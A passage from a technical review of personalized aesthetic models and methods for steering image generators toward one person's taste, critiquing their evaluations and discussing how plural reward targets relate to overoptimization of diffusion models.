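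Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may capture someone's preferences at a given moment better than that person's future self. The comparison doesn't support so strong a claim, because a second rating contains noise twice and a model's prediction contains it once. Write the two ratings as

first rating = stable taste + e₁

second rating = stable taste + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent fluctuations with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between the ratings is e₁ − e₂, which has a variance of 2σ². A perfect model would predict the stable taste exactly, so its error would be only e₁, with a variance of σ². An imperfect model that misses the stable taste by an amount with variance b² has a total error variance of σ² + b². It beats the second rating whenever b is smaller than σ.

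Suppose σ is 0.5 points and the errors are normally distributed. The second ratings would differ from the first by 0.56 points on average, and a perfect model would have a mean absolute error of 0.40. A model with an error of 0.55 would have a lower error than the second ratings, even though its predictions would miss the person's stable taste by almost as much as the person's ratings fluctuate (b would be about 0.47).

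If a model predicts someone's ratings better than their own second rating does, this shows that the model is closer to their stable taste than a single one of their ratings is. The person could come closer by rating the photographs on several days and averaging the results. Models also have an advantage in this comparison because they are trained to avoid extreme predictions when the rating is uncertain, whereas people who rate a photograph again are not trying to predict their earlier answer.

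Data from Hayashi and colleagues also suggest that models could improve a lot. Their participants' repeated ratings differed by 0.71 to 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.47 to 0.53 on a five-point scale. Dividing by √2 gives an error of roughly 0.33 to 0.38 for a perfect model. The comparison with 0.549 is rough because the pictures were different and Hayashi and colleagues had excluded the least consistent raters.

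Abe and colleagues' comparison also depends on predicting how high or low a person's ratings are overall. The average rating of the other 29 participants predicted a person's ratings less well than most of the models did, but the researchers did not adjust that average for how generously each person rated. They also did not train the network on average ratings as a control, so it is unclear how much private taste it learned. They do not mention excluding the 300 photographs from the network's first round of training, so it may already have been trained on those photographs' average PARA ratings.

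The sample was small and narrow. All 30 participants were in their twenties, 25 were men, and the interviews were in Japanese. The predictor with the lowest error may also not be the one that users think best matches their taste. When participants saw each predictor's ordering of nine photographs and picked the orderings closest to their own taste, the predictors ranked differently than they did by error.

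### Whom a model is right for

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between people. *Correct for Whom*, by Goree and colleagues, centers on this problem and connects it to a dispute in philosophy. Immanuel Kant held that people who set aside their personal interests should agree about beauty. Feminist critics reply that supposedly universal standards reflect the people who set them. If Kant is right, a dataset's average scores should predict everyone's choices about equally well, whereas if the critics are right, they should predict some people's choices better than others'.

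Goree and colleagues used the average scores in AADB to predict which of two photographs each of their 165 participants would enjoy more, or whether they would choose neither. Accuracy ranged from 28.75% to 57.5% across participants, and for 12 of them it was worse than random guessing. The researchers take this as support for the feminist position.

The observed range of 29 percentage points is not good evidence on its own, though. Each participant judged 80 test pairs, which gives a standard error of about 5.5 points. Among 165 people, chance alone would produce a range of about 30 points even if the scores suited everyone equally well.

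Hayashi and colleagues provide better evidence of real differences. For artworks, their average model's predictions correlated with each person's ratings at a mean of 0.468, with a standard deviation of 0.201 across people. With 50 test pictures per person, chance would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so the average model does predict some people's ratings much better than others'. With the best personal model, the mean rose to 0.539 and the standard deviation fell to 0.152, which suggests that personalization helped most for people whose ratings the average model predicted poorly. For fashion and landscapes, the standard deviation hardly changed.

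Goree and colleagues advise against using benchmark datasets to evaluate personalized models. A later paper, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application* (Goree, Domingo and Crandall, 2025), proposes an evaluation based on a camera app instead. The warning makes sense for benchmarks that contain only average scores, but a benchmark that keeps each person's ratings separate can still show whether a model has learned individual taste, if researchers use the right controls.

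### A checklist

1. Keep the test pictures out of every stage of training, including the training of any average model that the personal model starts from.
2. Calculate Spearman correlations or pairwise accuracy within each person before averaging. Report how many people had to be left out because the model gave all their pictures the same score.
3. Retrain the same model on average ratings, using every picture for which an average is available. Then give the personal model another user's history in place of the right one. If accuracy barely falls, the model is not using personal taste.
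4. Repeat the comparison on the people who agree least with the average, and choose them from ratings outside the test.
5. Test pairs on which two people have clear and opposite preferences, with one person on each side. Run a pooled model on the same pairs to confirm that it scores 50%.
6. Ask people to rate some of the test pictures again on another day. Divide the average difference between their two ratings by √2 to estimate the error of a perfect model.
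7. Report how much accuracy varies from person to person and how much of that variation chance would produce. Calculate margins of error by resampling people, because 13,000 judgments from 27 people are still a sample of 27.

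## Steering an image generator towards one person

Systems that steer an image generator towards one person first learn what the person likes from their choices, ratings, liked pictures or comments, then use this to change what the generator makes. If the result disappoints, the system may have misjudged the person's taste, or the generator may not have followed a correct description of it.

### Taste as a weighted sum

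The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives each picture one hidden score. A per-user version gives the picture a different score for each person, built from components that everyone shares:

r_u(x, c) = λ_u1 · s_1(x, c) + λ_u2 · s_2(x, c) + … + λ_uk · s_k(x, c)

Each component s measures one aspect of a picture x made from a prompt c, such as how vivid its colours are. The weights λ are specific to person u, and a negative weight means the person dislikes that aspect. As in the ordinary formula, the gap between two pictures' scores determines the odds that the person chooses one over the other.

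Suppose there are two components, vividness and detail. Picture A scores 3 for vividness and 1 for detail, and picture B scores 1 and 3.

| | Weights (vividness, detail) | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 73% |
| Sam | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Average of their weights | (0.25, 0.75) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 27% |

A model with the average weights would show both of them B, though Nora prefers A.

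To learn someone's weights, a developer can start them at zero and adjust them after each choice:

change in λ = step size × (1 − P) × (components of chosen picture − components of rejected picture)

P is the probability that the model assigned to the choice before the adjustment, so surprising choices move the weights most. If Nora picks A over B and the step size is 0.5, her weights become 0.5 for vividness and −0.5 for detail. If she then picks the more detailed of two equally vivid pictures, with a gap of 2 points in detail, the model assigned that choice a probability of 27%, so her weight for detail rises by 0.73, to 0.23. Her weight for vividness stays at 0.5 because the pictures were equally vivid.

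*Personalize at Test Time* introduced PAT, which uses 50 components, in October 2026. Its developers had a multimodal language model check 50,000 pictures for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. They compressed the results into 50 numbers and trained a small network to compute similar scores from any picture and its prompt. A new user then needs only 50 weights. A penalty on large weights keeps them from growing without limit when the user has made only a few choices and all are consistent.

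To handle people with little history, PAT splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, λ_u = G + b_u, and penalizes only the personal part. Someone who has made no choices gets G, which represents the group's shared taste.

PAT correctly predicted 77.1% of held-out choices by 631 Pick-a-Pic users (50 choices each), compared with 69.5% when all users shared one set of weights. This is a good control, because the two versions differ only in whether the weights are personal. But Pick-a-Pic's application kept the winning picture for the next comparison, so the same picture often appears in several of a user's pairs. The paper does not mention keeping such pairs together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so some of the gain may come from pictures that a user had already judged in training.

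*PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum, but its components are K base user types instead of visual attributes. For example, a new user might be 70% a type that favours muted realism and 30% a type that favours bright fantasy. Logistic regression, which amounts to the same Bradley–Terry fit, finds the weights from the user's choices. The weights form the user embedding that steers the generator.

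### Taste in words

Weights on 50 learned components are hard for a user to read or correct. Lee and colleagues published a more readable alternative, PIGReward, in November 2025. It has two parts, both based on a multimodal language model with 7 billion parameters. The first writes an explanation of why a person preferred the winner in each pair of pictures they judged. The second uses these explanations to infer which criteria matter to that person for a given pair, scores both pictures on each criterion, and picks the one with the higher total.

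PIGReward predicted 84.9% of choices on PIGBench but only 63.8% on Pick-a-Pic. The PIGBench percentages are consistent with a test of only 106 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 7 points. PIGBench also leaves out pictures that people seemed likely to agree on, which favours a personal model.

The explanations may be plausible without being true. To train the first part, Lee and colleagues had the model explain both the real choice and the opposite one, then trained it to favour the explanation of the real choice. Because the model can justify either choice, it can also produce a reason for one that someone made carelessly, and that reason then becomes part of the person's profile.

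An earlier system, *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), asked users to describe their taste once, by commenting on a few pictures. A language model turned the comments into lists of visual attributes, which guided an existing generator. PAT's 512 attributes come from ViPer's list.

Comments can explain a preference that would take many choices to reveal. For example, someone who rejects a portrait can say that they like the face but not the harsh light. But people may struggle to describe their taste or give the answer they think sounds best. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, give this as a reason to learn from choices instead.

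Methods also differ in whether they use dislikes. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (2025) criticizes earlier work for neglecting disliked pictures and the tastes that users share. A collection of liked pictures may show that someone saves many landscapes, but if it contains no portraits, it doesn't show whether they dislike portraits or have rarely seen one.

### Training one generator for many people

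PPD, built by Dang and colleagues, fine-tunes a single generator on many people's choices, conditioning it on an embedding of the person who made each choice. A multimodal language model takes as input four of that person's choices, including the prompts and both pictures, and its hidden state serves as the user embedding. Added layers feed this embedding into the generator alongside the prompt.

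Training uses a version of direct preference optimization. It adds the same amount of noise to the chosen and rejected pictures, then asks the new and original generators to predict the noise ε in each one. For a noisy picture x, let

d(x) = ‖ε − new(x, c, u)‖² − ‖ε − original(x, c)‖²

This is how much worse the new generator predicts the noise than the original does. The loss is

loss = −log S( −w · [d(chosen) − d(rejected)] )

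where S is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and w is a positive constant. The loss falls when the new generator gets better at reconstructing the chosen picture relative to the rejected one, which makes it more likely to produce pictures like the chosen one.

Suppose w is 10 and the original generator has an error of 1.0 on both pictures. If the new generator's error is 0.8 on the chosen picture and 1.1 on the rejected one, then d(chosen) − d(rejected) is −0.3 and the loss is 0.05. For a second person who chose the other picture, the same errors would give a loss of 3.05. Both losses can be low only if the generator uses the user embedding, u, to produce different errors for the two people.

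To check the embeddings, Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 300 users an embedding came from. The right person was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. But the embeddings also contain information about the prompts, which Pick-a-Pic users wrote themselves, so the classifier may have recognized someone who often asks for anime characters without learning which anime pictures they prefer.

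The paper's abstract reports that PPD beat Stable Cascade, the generator it started from, in an average of 76% of comparisons. The detailed results show win rates of 83% for users seen in training and 78% for unseen users, which average 81%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. GPT-4o judged all of these comparisons, using four of each person's earlier choices as a guide.

Even if the judge was right, these figures do not measure personalization alone. Stable Cascade had not had this preference training, so PPD's pictures could win partly because they suited people in general. Dang and colleagues compared PPD with a generator tuned on pooled choices, but they gave win rates only for simulated users. PIPE also trains a generator with direct preference optimization, and its abstract reports a win rate of 63.2% over PPD and 66.2% over the generator SDXL.

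### Adjusting the generator from inside

Premier learns the user embedding directly through the image generator instead of taking it from a language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Premier*, built it on the generator FLUX.1-dev, which scales and shifts its internal signals according to a modulation vector y. Premier adds a personal adjustment for each word of the prompt:

y_i = y + Δ(user embedding, word i)

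The same taste can therefore affect "street" and "dog" differently. Training on 1,000 users leaves the generator's parameters fixed. It adjusts the embeddings and the network that computes Δ so that the generator can more easily reproduce the pictures each user liked.

At first, Premier made similar pictures for everyone, so Wang and colleagues added a dispersion loss, which penalizes adjustments that are too alike across users. With this loss, 87.6% of Premier's pictures beat FLUX.1-dev's according to ViPer's preference model, compared with 61.8% without it. But the loss pushes users' adjustments apart whether or not their tastes differ, so it may exaggerate small differences. Wang and colleagues found that giving the loss too much weight made the pictures match users' preferences less well.

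They also compared Premier with fine-tuning a separate set of LoRA parameters for each person:

| | Premier | LoRA for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over FLUX.1-dev (ViPer's model as judge) | 87.6% | 90.6% |
| Training time for a new user | 30 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| Storage per user | 61 KB | 10.7 MB |
| Shared storage | 1.8 GB | none |

LoRA had the higher win rate, but Premier's pictures scored slightly higher on a separate measure of visual similarity to the ones people liked. LoRA also followed prompts less well, for example drawing two aeroplanes when the prompt specified three. Premier needs less storage than LoRA once there are more than about 170 users.

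### Choosing the picture's features first

REBECA can generate images for a particular user without a prompt. Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained it on the FLICKR-AES ratings in *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, counting a 4 or 5 as a like. A small diffusion model takes the user's identity and the instruction "like" and refines random noise into a CLIP embedding, the list of features that CLIP would compute from a picture. An existing generator then turns the embedding into a picture.

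The small model trains in under ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. It predicts features both with and without information about the user, then exaggerates the difference:

output = without user + ω · (with user − without user)

A larger ω concentrates the pictures on the person's dominant preferences and makes them less varied. REBECA works without a prompt, so it determines the subject of each picture as well as the style. It therefore suits a feed of recommended pictures better than a request for a particular one.

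Patron and colleagues tested whether the pictures really depend on the user with a permutation test:

1. Generate 30 pictures for each user.
2. Have a separate model, the verifier, estimate how likely each user is to like their own pictures, and average the results.
3. Shuffle the pictures among users at random and calculate the average again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real assignment) / 1,001.

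The real assignment scored almost six standard deviations above the shuffled ones, with p below 0.001, the lowest value 1,000 shuffles can give. Shuffling doesn't change the pictures, so their general quality can't explain this difference, though it could explain a win rate over the original generator.

The test does not measure how much better the right pictures are. If the real average were 0.62 and the shuffled averages clustered around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.003, the result would be more than six standard deviations above chance, but users might barely notice the difference. Patron and colleagues trained the verifier on the same ratings as REBECA, so both models could make the same mistakes about someone's taste.

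### Searching with an unchanged generator

PAT adjusts the starting noise and leaves the generator unchanged, like ReNO, the method used in the audit of race and gender, but it follows the gradient of one person's score. Each adjustment requires generating the picture again. PAT's developers used 30 adjustments with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which takes 30 denoising steps to make a picture. One picture therefore takes about 900 steps instead of 30, plus the gradient calculations.

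PAT's pictures beat the unmodified generator's in 63.0% of comparisons when GPT-5.5 judged them. Scores from general-purpose pooled models such as PickScore and HPS hardly changed, so they don't explain the gain. Under the same judge, the developers' own version of PPD won 58.5% of the time. Adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt won 55.7% of the time, a modest gain that needs no training. Dang and colleagues found that such descriptions can make a generator's pictures stray from what the user asked for.

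Maerten and colleagues used the PAMELA predictor in a prompt search that changes only the wording. The search tries 20 versions of the prompt in each of up to five rounds, so one request can require 100 pictures, but it stops early if the score doesn't improve for two rounds in a row.

This search needs no access to the generator's internals, so a developer could use it with a commercial service. It changed lighting, camera angle and viewpoint. When Maerten and colleagues repeated the search for the same user, it produced similar elements. For one person, both runs turned houseplants against raw concrete into a scene with a "mystical forest". This suggests the search follows the predictor reliably, but the user had not asked for a forest. A safer search would also check each picture against the original prompt.

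The following table compares the routes. The data column gives what each study used, which is not necessarily the minimum.

| System | Data from each person | Work to add a person | Extra work per picture | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD | 4 choices | One pass through a language model | Little | How the generator responds to any prompt |
| Premier | 8 liked pictures | 30 minutes of training | About 1 second | Style, colour, shapes and composition |
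| REBECA | About 920 ratings | Retraining a small model | A short first stage | Subject and style, without a prompt |
| PAT | 11 or more choices | Fitting 50 weights | About 30 times the usual denoising | Whatever different starting noise can change |
| PAMELA with prompt search | 15 ratings for a new user | Finding similar users | Up to 100 pictures | Anything a prompt can describe |

PPD and Premier take more work to set up, because a developer has to train them on many users' data for a particular generator. They make sense for a service that produces many pictures per person, but searching is simpler for someone who wants a single good picture.

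### Who judges the result

The person whose taste a system models can best judge whether the system worked, but few studies ask them. Maerten and colleagues note that most earlier methods used synthetic personas, which are invented users whose preferences come from a program. Other studies start with real people's choices and then have a model decide what those people would like.

| Result | Judge |
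|---|---|
| PPD over Stable Cascade: 76% in the abstract, 83% and 78% in the detailed results | GPT-4o, shown four of the user's choices |
| PIPE over SDXL: 66.2% | Not stated in the abstract, which refers to "individual reward functions" |
| Premier over FLUX.1-dev: 87.6% | ViPer's preference model, shown 20 of the user's liked and disliked pictures |
| REBECA over shuffled pictures: almost 6 standard deviations | A model trained on the same ratings |
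| PAT over Stable Diffusion 3.5: 63.0% | GPT-5.5, given a written profile based on ten of the user's choices |

None of the judges in this table was the person whose taste the generator was meant to match. Wang and colleagues also asked 40 human experts, who preferred Premier's pictures to those of competing systems. But the experts had to guess someone else's taste from six pictures that person had liked.

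Lee and colleagues used PIGReward to train a model that rewrites prompts for each user, then had the people who had supplied the PIGBench rankings compare the results. These users preferred the pictures made from the rewritten prompts to ones made from the original prompts or from prompts tuned for general appeal. Maerten and colleagues also had users compare the pictures from their prompt search, in a study that the next section covers.

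Simulated users are still useful for checking whether a method can recover a known taste. The PAT paper tested its method on five simulated users, each with fixed weights on five existing scores, such as colourfulness and PickScore. After 100 choices, PAT predicted about 90% of their further choices. This was much easier than predicting real people, because the simulated users chose by the same kind of weighted sum that PAT fits and never made a careless choice. Even so, the recovered weights were sometimes far from the true ones. For one user, PAT gave PickScore a weight of 0.44 when the true value was 0.22.

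Such errors matter more for steering than for prediction. If two scores usually rise together, mixing up their weights barely affects the ranking of existing pictures. But a generator that optimizes the combined score can raise one without the other, and the wrong weights then steer it away from the pictures the person would prefer.

A language model's reliability as a judge depends heavily on the procedure. Dang and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched people's real choices 83% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on Pick-a-Pic, giving it examples of each user's choices, and it was right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Dang and colleagues asked about each pair twice, swapping the pictures the second time, and discarded inconsistent answers, which would have removed many hard cases. The two teams also used different prompts and samples.

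Even if the 83% accuracy figure is correct, it is hard to reconcile with PPD's results. If the judge's errors were random, it would choose PPD's pictures 83% of the time only if the users preferred them every time. It is more likely that PPD's pictures were easier to judge than the real pairs, or that GPT-4o favoured them for qualities the users might not value.

PAT instructs GPT-5.5 to ignore image quality and consider only subject and style. This helps separate personal taste from general appeal, but a real user cares about both. PAT does not report how well GPT-5.5's profiles predicted real choices, or test whether pictures optimized for a user beat ones optimized for other users.

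A judge that compares new pictures with old favourites may also reward imitation. On PIP, whose users have more varied histories, ViPer's model gave Premier an average score of 0.720, barely above the 0.715 it gave Bagel, a general-purpose model that copied the style of a single liked picture. The *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) has a similar weakness. A system passes if a human or model judge cannot tell its output from something the person might plausibly create or share, so a picture the person is tired of seeing can still pass.

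### New users

Most systems handle new users (the cold-start problem) by reusing what they learned from other users. PAT starts from the crowd's weights, and the PAMELA predictor mixes the embeddings of similar users. Premier also mixes existing embeddings but learns the proportions from pictures the new user liked, so it fits 1,000 proportions instead of the 30,720 numbers in a new embedding.

When a user had liked fewer than eight pictures, Premier's mixtures worked better than training a new embedding. With longer histories, a new embedding scored higher, though the pictures looked much the same. The mixtures also worked less well when Wang and colleagues trained on 100 users instead of 1,000, with the win rate over FLUX.1-dev falling from 88% to 71% in a test on 20 people. Someone whose taste isn't a blend of the tastes in the training data may need a longer history.

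PAT's results suggest that the crowd's preferences do not solve the problem by themselves. Splitting the weights into shared and personal parts improved accuracy by about one percentage point for people with 21 to 60 training choices, but made no difference for those with 11 to 20. But the comparison version also pulled each person's weights towards the crowd's, so these results do not test whether borrowing from the crowd helps. REBECA looks people up by identity, so it cannot make pictures for a new user until the developer retrains it.

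### When taste changes

A profile based on everything a person has ever chosen will be slow to reflect changes in their taste. Patron and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work, and none of these studies followed users over time. With a weighted-sum model, a developer could gradually reduce the influence of old choices. If someone makes ten choices a month and each choice loses half its influence every six months, their history will never count for more than about 92 new choices, however long they use the service. That should be enough, since PAT was 77% accurate for people with 31 to 60 training choices.

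Forgetting works only if new choices contain new information, and personalization can prevent that. In the earlier example, Nora's choice between two equally vivid pictures left her weight for vividness unchanged. If the service has learned that she likes vivid colour and makes every picture vivid, her later choices can't show that she has grown tired of it, so the service keeps making vivid pictures. PAT's developers and Patron and colleagues both warn that personalization may strengthen people's existing preferences or biases.

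Accuracy measures can hide this problem. Patron and colleagues tested REBECA on four simulated users who each preferred one shape in one colour. A method that made a single typical picture for each user matched their preferences every time, while REBECA's more varied pictures did so about 79% of the time. Choosing between the methods on accuracy alone would favour the first, which shows each user the same picture repeatedly.

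A developer can help keep a user's profile accurate by making some pictures that don't follow it. If a service shows four pictures at a time, one could come from the unpersonalized generator and another could deliberately change a trait that the profile favours. The user's choices would then show whether the profile is still right, though they may not like some of these pictures. PPD makes it easy to produce unpersonalized pictures because its training sometimes leaves out the user embedding, so the same generator can work with or without it. The service could also let users adjust the strength of personalization and delete old choices, so that they can correct the profile even if the system doesn't notice that their taste has changed.

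## Testing whether plural targets resist overoptimization

Optimizing a generator for any score, pooled or personal, can produce pictures that score well but that people dislike. Plural targets might delay this, because they are closer to what each viewer wants and record where people disagree. But they might also make it happen sooner, because each person supplies few ratings.

### Choosing the gold reward

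Whether a picture counts as overoptimized depends on whose judgment the researcher uses. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each rate a generator's original picture 6 out of 10. A developer then optimizes the picture for Ana, and she rates the result 9, Ben rates it 6 and Cleo rates it 4.

| Gold reward | Original picture | Optimized for Ana | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own rating | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Average of the three | 6 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
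| Lowest of the three | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Ana's own rating is the right gold reward for a service that makes pictures for her alone. The average rating suits a generator that gives everyone the same pictures, and the lowest rating suits a picture that many people have to look at together. A panel should consist of people whose ratings weren't used to train the reward model, since the model may have learned the quirks of its raters. People also have to rate the optimized pictures, because their earlier ratings don't measure how they react to flaws that appear only under heavy optimization.

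*GARDO* (2025) defines reward hacking as the case where a generator that maximizes the proxy reward scores lower on the true reward than the original generator did. The true reward can peak and then fall without meeting this definition. If people's ratings start at 6, rise to 8 and then fall to 7, the developer has optimized too far but still has a better generator than the original. A study that measures ratings only before and after optimization would miss the peak.

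Other reward models are a poor substitute for people. In the Pref-GRPO study, Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2, and its pictures became oversaturated. Yet three models not used in the training (PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor) all scored the oversaturated generator above the original. Results can also depend on which reward model is used for the evaluation. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, picked starting noise by its predicted HPSv2 score. The resulting picture scored higher than the ordinary one under HPSv2 for 52 to 58 of 100 prompts, but it scored higher under all four reward models they tried for only 12 to 16.

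### A closer target, learned from fewer ratings

If the gold reward is one person's judgment, a personal target has a clear advantage. When scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, the expected benefit of best-of-n selection is

gain = r · m(n)

Here r is the correlation between the score and the person's ratings, and m(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 when n is 100. The gain is measured in standard deviations of the person's ratings.

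For the abstract paintings in the Vienna study, a perfect model of the average would have an r of 0.43, and a perfect model of one person's taste would have an r of 0.86. Picking the best of 100 pictures would therefore gain 1.1 standard deviations with the average model and 2.2 with the personal one. The difference between current models is much smaller. For PAMELA's unseen users, r was 0.47 for the personal predictor and 0.44 for HPSv3, so the gains would be about 1.18 and 1.11.

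These correlations already include the noise from learning someone's taste from 15 ratings. This noise lowers r, but as long as r is positive, the gain never turns negative, however many pictures the developer generates. This agrees with the earlier result from Gao and colleagues for simple random error. Having few ratings per person is therefore not enough to cause overoptimization, which comes from errors that optimization can exploit.

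A small sample makes such mistakes more likely. If three of the 15 pictures Ana rated happened to be blue, and she liked them for other reasons, her model may reward blue in every picture. Light optimization would make her pictures slightly bluer, and heavy optimization would make them very blue. A pooled model trained on ratings from thousands of people is less likely to make this particular mistake.

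Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the comparisons throughout their generator's training, and its score on a test of prompt-following fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Because the reversals were random, the errors mostly cancelled out. A mistake in Ana's reward model would push the generator in the same direction at every step, so this experiment doesn't show that such a mistake would be harmless.

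### Errors that cancel and errors that models share

Per-user models could also protect against one another's mistakes. If a developer averages the scores of n models whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

Averaging ten models removes 72% of the error variance when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, but only 18% when ρ is 0.8. The developer could instead use the lowest score as the reward. A garish picture that nine users' models overrate would then still get a low reward if the tenth model scored it low.

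Both rules depend on the models making different mistakes, but per-user models usually share most of their parts. The PAMELA predictor, for example, uses the same image encoder and network for everyone. If the encoder produces nearly the same features for a hand with six fingers as for a normal hand, no user's score will drop, even though every user would object.

Researchers have tested combinations of reward models, but the models represent different qualities or datasets rather than different people. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) cited successful ensembles for language models and expressed the hope that ensembles would also work for diffusion models. Results for images have been mixed.

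Some biases differ between models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that optimization makes pictures reddish under HPSv2, purple under PickScore and overexposed under ImageReward. They argue that combining models with opposite biases produces a compromise between the biases rather than cancelling them. Wang and colleagues likewise found that adding CLIP's score to HPSv2's reduced the oversaturation without eliminating it.

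Hong and colleagues found that ensembles only partly prevented reward hacking, because a wide range of reward models all allowed pictures with visible artefacts. Adding a small model trained specifically to penalize artefacts made the pictures more realistic. This suggests that a few examples of artefacts are more useful for preventing them than additional judgments of beauty.

Combined rewards work best when each one measures something the others do not. *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores of a human preference model, an object detector and a model that answers questions about pictures. People gave the resulting pictures a visual quality score of 2.063, compared with 0.218 when the question-answering model was the only reward. The generator trained on that single reward still did slightly better on four of six automatic tests of prompt-following. The human study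 did not include a generator trained on the preference model alone, so the improvement may have come more from adding a preference model than from averaging. Adding a fourth reward lowered the scores on all six automatic tests.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar benefit. Training a generator only to include the requested objects led to missing or simplified backgrounds, while adding a preference score gave richer scenes.

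A developer can also combine models without adding up their scores. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 16 pictures per prompt and scored each one for general preference, prompt match and aesthetics. One picture dominates another if it does at least as well on every score. Their method, CaPO, trains the generator to favour pictures that no other picture dominates over pictures at the bottom of the ranking.

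| Win rate over the original SDXL | General preference | Prompt match | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaPO trained on aesthetics alone | 54.1% | 49.6% | 83.1% |
| CaPO trained on all three | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |

The same models that supplied the training signal also scored these results, so the table cannot reveal mistakes they share. But the selection rule would suit per-user models. In the earlier example of D (half 9s, half 3s) and E (all 6.5), neither picture dominates the other, so the rule would keep both, whereas a rule based on the lowest score would reject D. CaPO's later training step averages the scores, however, so a developer who wanted to protect divisive pictures would have to change that step too.

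### Caution where raters disagree

A score distribution lets a developer avoid pictures that risk very low ratings. The best-known test of this idea was done on language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on raters' choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Some raters had chosen the more helpful response, while others had chosen the one that better avoided complying with harmful requests. The researchers combined all the choices without indicating which criterion each rater had used. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score.

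The test involved jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Many set helpfulness against harmlessness. For example, a jailbroken response might score 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while a refusal might score 4 and 6.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Refusal | 5 | 1 | 4 |

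An ordinary average favours the jailbroken response over the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that with a cautious score, the reward model ranked jailbroken responses higher much less often. The distributions also showed that the dataset combined conflicting aims, although the model was not given this information.

This is good evidence that a predicted spread can contain useful information about conflicts in the training data. It is weaker evidence about overoptimization, because the experiment measured how the reward model ranked responses, not what a chatbot would produce after heavy training against the cautious score.

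The result may also transfer poorly to taste, because a low harmlessness score is a good reason to reject a response, but one person's dislike of abstract art is no reason to keep it from those who love it. Avoiding divisive pictures is correct if the gold reward is the rating of the panel's worst-off member, but it can make the outcome worse if the gold reward is the target person's own judgment.

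A model trained to predict the distribution of people's ratings may also miss new kinds of flaw. It learns to predict a wide spread of ratings for images like those its raters disagreed about. If the raters never saw a particular flaw, the model may predict uniformly high ratings for an image that has it. Disagreement among several separately trained models could give a better warning, unless they all use an encoder that misses the flaw.

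### Remedies that leave the target alone

Plural targets are an alternative to remedies that change how a generator learns from a pooled score. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that better rewards cannot solve overoptimization. If nothing limits how far the generator may drift from the original model, it maximizes the average reward by producing only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt, however accurate the reward is.

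The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean this loss of variety, not a fall in how highly people rate the images. The argument still applies to plural targets, because a perfect per-user reward would give Ana and Ben different pictures but would give each of them the same picture every time they repeated a prompt. Any target therefore needs a limit on drift, such as the KL penalty, to prevent this.

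*MIRA* (2025) searches over starting noise and limits drift by keeping the finished pictures close to what the original generator would make. People preferred its pictures to those from DNO, an earlier search method, 80.3% of the time. The experiments used ordinary pooled reward models.

Wang and colleagues blame a different part of the procedure for the oversaturation under HPSv2, which became severe after about 160 training steps. GRPO generates a group of pictures for each prompt and turns each picture's reward R into an advantage:

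advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four pictures score 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if they had scored 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. A trivial difference in score therefore affects training as strongly as a large one. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a model compare every pair of pictures in the group and rewards each picture by its share of wins. This share is a Borda count within the group, except that the judgments come from one model instead of many people. Pref-GRPO avoided the oversaturation and raised the prompt-following score from 61.3 for the original generator to 69.5. Training directly on HPSv2 lowered it to 58.8.

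Pref-GRPO also used a different reward model, so Wang and colleagues ran a control with UnifiedReward, a pooled model whose scores had made pictures unnaturally dark. They kept the same model but converted its scores into win rates, and the darkening became much weaker.

The control shows that the procedure matters, but it does not confirm the explanation. Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, and a picture that scores only 0.001 higher than another gets a full win. The benefit may instead come from limiting the effect of extreme scores. Suppose a flaw in the reward gives one picture in a group of eight a score far above the other seven, which all score the same. Its advantage is 2.65 when computed from raw scores. When the advantage is computed from win rates and the pictures are clearly ranked, the top picture gets 1.53, however large its lead.

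Shen and colleagues also kept a pooled reward, HPSv2.1, and changed how they used it. Their method, SRPO, scores the same picture twice, with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and then with words for an unwanted one:

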